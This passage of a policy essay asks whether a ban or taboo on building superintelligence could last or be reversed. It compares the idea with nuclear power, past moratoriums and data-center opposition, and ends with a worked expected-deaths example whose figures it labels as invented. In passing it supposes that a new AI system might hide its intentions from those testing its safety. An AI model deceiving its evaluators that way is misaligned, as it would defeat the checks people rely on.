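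The Annenberg surveys distinguish the two attitudes more directly. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country stayed at about 40 percent. Among people who used AI often, 29 percent expected harm, compared with 54 percent of those who never used it. Yet 60 percent of frequent users opposed a local data center, nearly the same share as among nonusers.

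A taboo also requires that people lose credibility for proposing the act. Leading AI companies openly say they intend to build superintelligence, and they still attract customers and investors.

A minority does treat AI as a moral matter. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies in which most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. That indifference to consequences is typical of a taboo. The same people tended to object to very different uses, which Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Schneider, in *A case for AI taboos*, proposes making it shameful for employers or schools to require people to automate their own work. If these feelings hardened into a taboo, it would target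 everyday AI.

The data-center movement could still broaden. Opposition to nuclear power also began with local fights, at Bodega Bay and Wyhl, and later produced national organizations. The movement might also slow AI without targeting superintelligence. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. But *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes candidates who tied the issue to the cost of living. Opposition that depends on electricity bills could fade if bills fell or if companies paid more of the cost.

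### Societies can resist a tempting technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studied nuclear power as a "resisted technological temptation", disputes the assumption, common in the AI industry, that someone will build any technology that is valuable enough. It estimates that using cheaply built reactors instead of coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, would save $20 per megawatt-hour, or $16 billion a year. At 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, it would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. If the reactors replaced gas, as they mostly would now, they would save almost no money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Either way, the benefits were substantial, and the United States was still able to forgo them.

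AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds two cases. Geoengineering, or artificially cooling the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but medical ethics kept companies from running them in time. In all three cases, strong social norms supported the formal rules. Regulators also had a reason to refuse, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

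The main weakness of these precedents, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that nobody could profit from most of the benefits. A utility earns nothing for the lung disease that its reactor prevents, and no company can charge everyone who benefits from a cooler climate. An AI company can charge for its product, so it has a stronger incentive to break a taboo.

Geoengineering also shows how suddenly a research taboo can weaken. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on studying it, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments remained rare, but a taboo on superintelligence would have to cover the research itself, which is where the geoengineering taboo weakened.

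### Short moratoriums and lasting ones

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, fears that a pause meant to be short would become permanent. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than a decade with no fixed end. He wrote that governments might ban AI outright, regulate it until nobody could afford to build it (as he thinks the United States did with reactors), or keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did when its three-month moratorium of 2011 turned into a closure law.

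Barnett contrasts moratoriums that ended quickly with ones that lasted:

| Activity | Moratorium began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research | 1974 | Scientists replaced it with safety rules in 1975 and 1976 |
| Research that makes some viruses more dangerous | 2014 | The US government resumed funding in 2017, with a new review |
| Nuclear weapons tests | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground |
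| Human reproductive cloning | 1990s | Many countries still ban it |

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, was short partly because the scientists who declared it wanted to do the experiments. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to match the precautions to the risk. Low-risk work could start first, and when it caused no harm, regulators relaxed the rules. Cloning bans rest largely on a moral objection that safety data could not resolve, and few people suffer from the lack of cloning, so hardly anyone campaigns to lift the bans.

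The petition against superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. A similar consensus on safety ended the DNA moratorium, but the public could still withhold its support for moral reasons, as it has with cloning. Miller's campaign, if it worked, would make that moral opposition more likely.

Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, particularly one that might hide its intentions. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, creating what he calls a compute overhang, so lifting the ban could allow a sudden jump in ability. A longer pause would make the potential jump larger and governments more nervous about allowing it.

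The weapons-test case fits his pattern less well than he suggests. The 1958 moratorium had no inspections and collapsed in 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. A lasting treaty came two years later, but it banned only tests that other countries could detect from a distance.

### Heninger's reply about a long halt

Barnett thinks that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because the cost of training powerful AI keeps falling. In 2023 he cited estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years and that better algorithms halve the computation needed, at least for image recognition, about every nine months. He calculated that cheaper hardware alone might cancel out a roughly tenfold rise in chip prices in about a decade. If both trends continued,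 this would take about two years.

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the nuclear case study, disagrees in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that no American reactor begun from then on would be finished until 2023. That person might have predicted nuclear war, economic collapse or dictatorship, none of which happened. Regulation made reactors unaffordable, other industries kept growing, and most people hardly noticed.

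Heninger expects the same of AI. Money and talent would go elsewhere during a long ban, sharply slowing progress in algorithms, so a rise in chip prices would hold AI back for more than two years. Governments could conveniently enforce the rules at the few companies able to make the most advanced chips. He also thinks invention is easier to stop than copying, because innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people that seldom re-form abroad.

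The history of nuclear power supports half of this argument. It shows that a rich country can do without a promising technology for decades and remain free and prosperous, although the United States had plenty of coal and gas to use instead. It does not show that ordinary institutions can stop a technology everywhere, because France, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China all kept building reactors while the United States ordered none, and nobody tried to stop those countries.

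Most of Heninger's precedents lasted about 50 years, which he considers useful evidence about a pause of 100 years but not one of 1,000. He argues that to last that long, an institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and that this would be no easier for a police state than for a regulator.

### Comparing the conditions

Seven features of the nuclear case affected how long the stigma lasted and how it weakened. Most of them would be different under a worldwide ban on superintelligence:

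| Condition | Nuclear power | A worldwide ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety record | Hundreds of reactors kept running | Evidence only from weaker AI |
| Idle capacity | Closed reactors in Japan and elsewhere | Chips that still run existing AI |
| Countries that never stopped | Several, including China | None, if the ban works |
| Exit condition | Usually none | Two, with no judge and no date |
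| Spread to harmless uses | Some, as with fusion | Likely |
| Rivals' incentives | Little to gain from another country's halt | Possibly a decisive advantage |
| A single error | Terrible but survivable | Possibly fatal to everyone |

The world's reactors kept running, so researchers could show from their record that nuclear power was safer than coal. Under a taboo on superintelligence, no such record could exist. Scientists could study weaker systems, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only at levels of ability where humanity could not recover from a failure. AI Impacts describes the same problem in geoengineering, where opponents object to experiments that haven't been shown to be safe, though only experiments could show that. The lack of a record might matter less to public opinion, which decades of reactor data did little to change, but it would be a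 serious obstacle to scientific consensus.

Countries that never stopped using nuclear power also helped to correct the stigma. Germans could see that France had low-carbon electricity, and governments that want reactors now can buy them from companies that never stopped building them. A ban on superintelligence would need to leave no such example, so if the ban were a mistake, people couldn't learn this from a prosperous neighbor. If some country built superintelligence anyway, the world would learn whether the ban had been justified, but might not survive doing so.

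Idle capacity, by contrast, makes a ban easier to reverse. Japan could restart reactors within a few years of deciding to, while a country without any has to wait a decade or more for a new one. Under the draft treaty, the chips would stay switched on in known places, running existing AI. A government that left the treaty could use them for training within weeks or months. This would make a mistaken ban easy to undo, but it would remove a safeguard that nuclear power has. When Europeans changed their minds in 2022, regulators still had years to examine each new reactor before it could start, and voters had years to reconsider.

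A written exit condition may not solve Barnett's problem. The German moratorium had one of a sort, a safety review, but parliament disregarded its favorable result. An exit condition matters only if some institution has the duty to decide whether it has been met. The petition doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how large a majority would count, or how often anyone would check.

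A taboo could also make the condition for lifting it impossible to meet. If proposing to build superintelligence discredits a scientist, scientists who come to believe it would be safe have good reason to keep quiet. Scientists would then still appear to oppose building it after the actual consensus had changed. Nuclear power avoided this problem because engineers and some scientists kept defending it in public. People who want a reversible ban therefore have a reason to prefer a law without Miller's moral campaign, although Miller doubts that such a law would ever pass.

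The stigma on nuclear power spread to fusion because both are called "nuclear". A ban on superintelligence would probably spread further, because a law has to restrict something measurable and nobody can measure superintelligence directly. The draft treaty restricts computation instead. By its own figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale, even for medicine. Of the 13 areas in the Annenberg survey, medical research is the only one where more Americans expect AI to do good than harm. AI Impacts adds that inspectors may struggle to tell a data center training an AI system from one updating a search engine, whereas nobody can mistake a reactor under construction for something else.

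Germany closed its reactors without making France more powerful or giving it a reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Heninger replies that governments don't know that superintelligence would make them rich or powerful, and have heard similar promises about other technologies. That was a fair point in 2023, but each advance in AI makes the promise more believable.

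The last condition matters most. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of reactors, so a stigma that prevents half of them prevents about half the harm. AI Impacts notes that a single superintelligent system might endanger the whole world. If so, a norm only as strong as the one against nuclear power would fail, because the nuclear norm slowed construction in many countries but did not stop hundreds of reactors from opening. Barnett doubts that the danger is so great and argues that AI trained to be helpful may be kinder than most people. If he is right, both errors are survivable and the nuclear comparison is much closer.

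### What a crisis would do

The stigma against nuclear power weakened because people came to need it, not because of evidence that it was safe. If a taboo on superintelligence weakened in the same way, it might last too long if it were mistaken, or end too soon if it were justified.

If scientists found a safe way to build superintelligence, a taboo on it would be mistaken, but it could easily outlast the one on reactors. Europeans who had rejected reactors saw part of the cost on their electricity bills in 2022, but patients wouldn't notice the lack of a drug that superintelligence might have invented. The pressure to reconsider might therefore have to come from an emergency, such as a pandemic that existing medicine and existing AI could not stop. Even then, the benefits of superintelligence would still be hypothetical, whereas the reactors that Belgium and California kept open were already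 supplying power. AI companies would lobby against the taboo, but the nuclear industry's lobbying didn't prevent a long taboo on reactors.

If the taboo on superintelligence is justified, emergencies are dangerous because they make people need a technology more without making it any safer. During the 2022 energy crisis, Europeans became more favorable even to coal. War would be the most dangerous kind of emergency for a ban, because a government that expected to lose, or suspected its enemy of cheating, could decide it had nothing to gain by waiting. The moratorium on nuclear weapons tests ended in such a crisis.

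Some taboos have survived such pressure. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when it was losing, partly because using one would immediately endanger the user through retaliation or the loss of allies. Whether a ban on superintelligence would hold in a war may depend on whether leaders believe the machine would threaten them as much as their enemies. Leaders who believe this have no reason to build it even when desperate, but those who see it as a powerful but risky weapon may well take the risk. Clear evidence of the danger may therefore protect a justified ban better than moral stigma, because disgust at AI companies would not convince leaders that the machine threatens them.

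The petition's requirement of both public buy-in and scientific consensus offers some protection, because an emergency could produce buy-in overnight but not consensus. Japan shows that public support and technical judgment can be kept separate. Most Japanese who took a side supported restarts by early 2023, but the nuclear regulator still rejected the Tsuruga 2 reactor on safety grounds in 2024. The separation was imperfect, since the regulator also gave utilities more time to build their anti-terrorism facilities. A regulator of superintelligence would face far more pressure and might not get a chance to correct a bad approval.

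### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much these two failures could matter. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose that:

- a disaster caused by superintelligence would kill all 8 billion people alive
- the chance of disaster is 10 percent if companies build it now, and 4 percent after 20 years of safety research
- each year of delay costs 10 million lives that superintelligence would have saved on average, allowing for the chance that it goes wrong
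- in any year there is a 3 percent chance of a crisis severe enough to end a ban

With no ban, the expected number of deaths is 10 percent of 8 billion, or 800 million. A ban that ends on time, after 20 years, reduces this to 4 percent of 8 billion, or 320 million, but the delay adds 10 million deaths a year, or 200 million. The total is 520 million, so the ban is worthwhile.

If the taboo instead outlasts the research and ends only when a crisis comes, the average further wait is 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 years. The delay then causes 530 million deaths, and the total death toll rises to 850 million, which is higher than with no ban.

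A crisis may also end the ban before the research is finished. The chance of getting through 20 years without a crisis is 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent. If a crisis does end the ban early, suppose the danger returns to 10 percent, or to 15 percent because governments are rushing. In both cases, the ban lasts about 15 years on average.

| What happens | Chance of disaster | Average delay | Expected deaths |
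|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 10% | None | 800 million |
| Ban ends on time | 4% | 20 years | 520 million |
| Ban outlasts the research | 4% | 53 years | 850 million |
| A crisis may end the ban early | 6.7% | 15 years | 690 million |
| The same, with a rush to build | 9.0% | 15 years | 870 million |

The same ban can be the best choice or nearly the worst, depending on how it ends. Its benefit also depends on how much safer the delay makes superintelligence, not only on how dangerous superintelligence is today. Cutting the risk by 6 percentage points is worth 480 million lives, which justifies up to 48 years of delay if 10 million lives are lost in each year of waiting. Cutting it by 1 point justifies only 8 years, even if the initial risk is the same 10 percent.

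Real estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much 20 years of research would reduce that chance, although the answer depends on the size of that reduction.

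The example counts only people alive today and treats a death now and a death in 20 years as equal. Both choices favor building sooner. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted all the people who might ever live and calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On his assumptions, the harm from a ban that lasted too long would be tiny compared with the harm from one that collapsed in a rush.

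The example also assumes that a world without superintelligence is safe. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Heninger quotes, estimated a chance of about 20 percent that AI would destroy the world, but a chance of more than 50 percent that a century without advanced AI would end in mass death or severe decline. At a constant yearly risk, 50 percent over a century is about 13 percent over 20 years, more than twice the 6 points gained from the research in the example. Severe decline is not as bad as extinction, so the two figures can't simply be subtracted, and Alexander himself thought that short, well-designed pauses could help. Heninger considers the 50 percent far too high and points out that the decades without new American reactors brought no such catastrophe.
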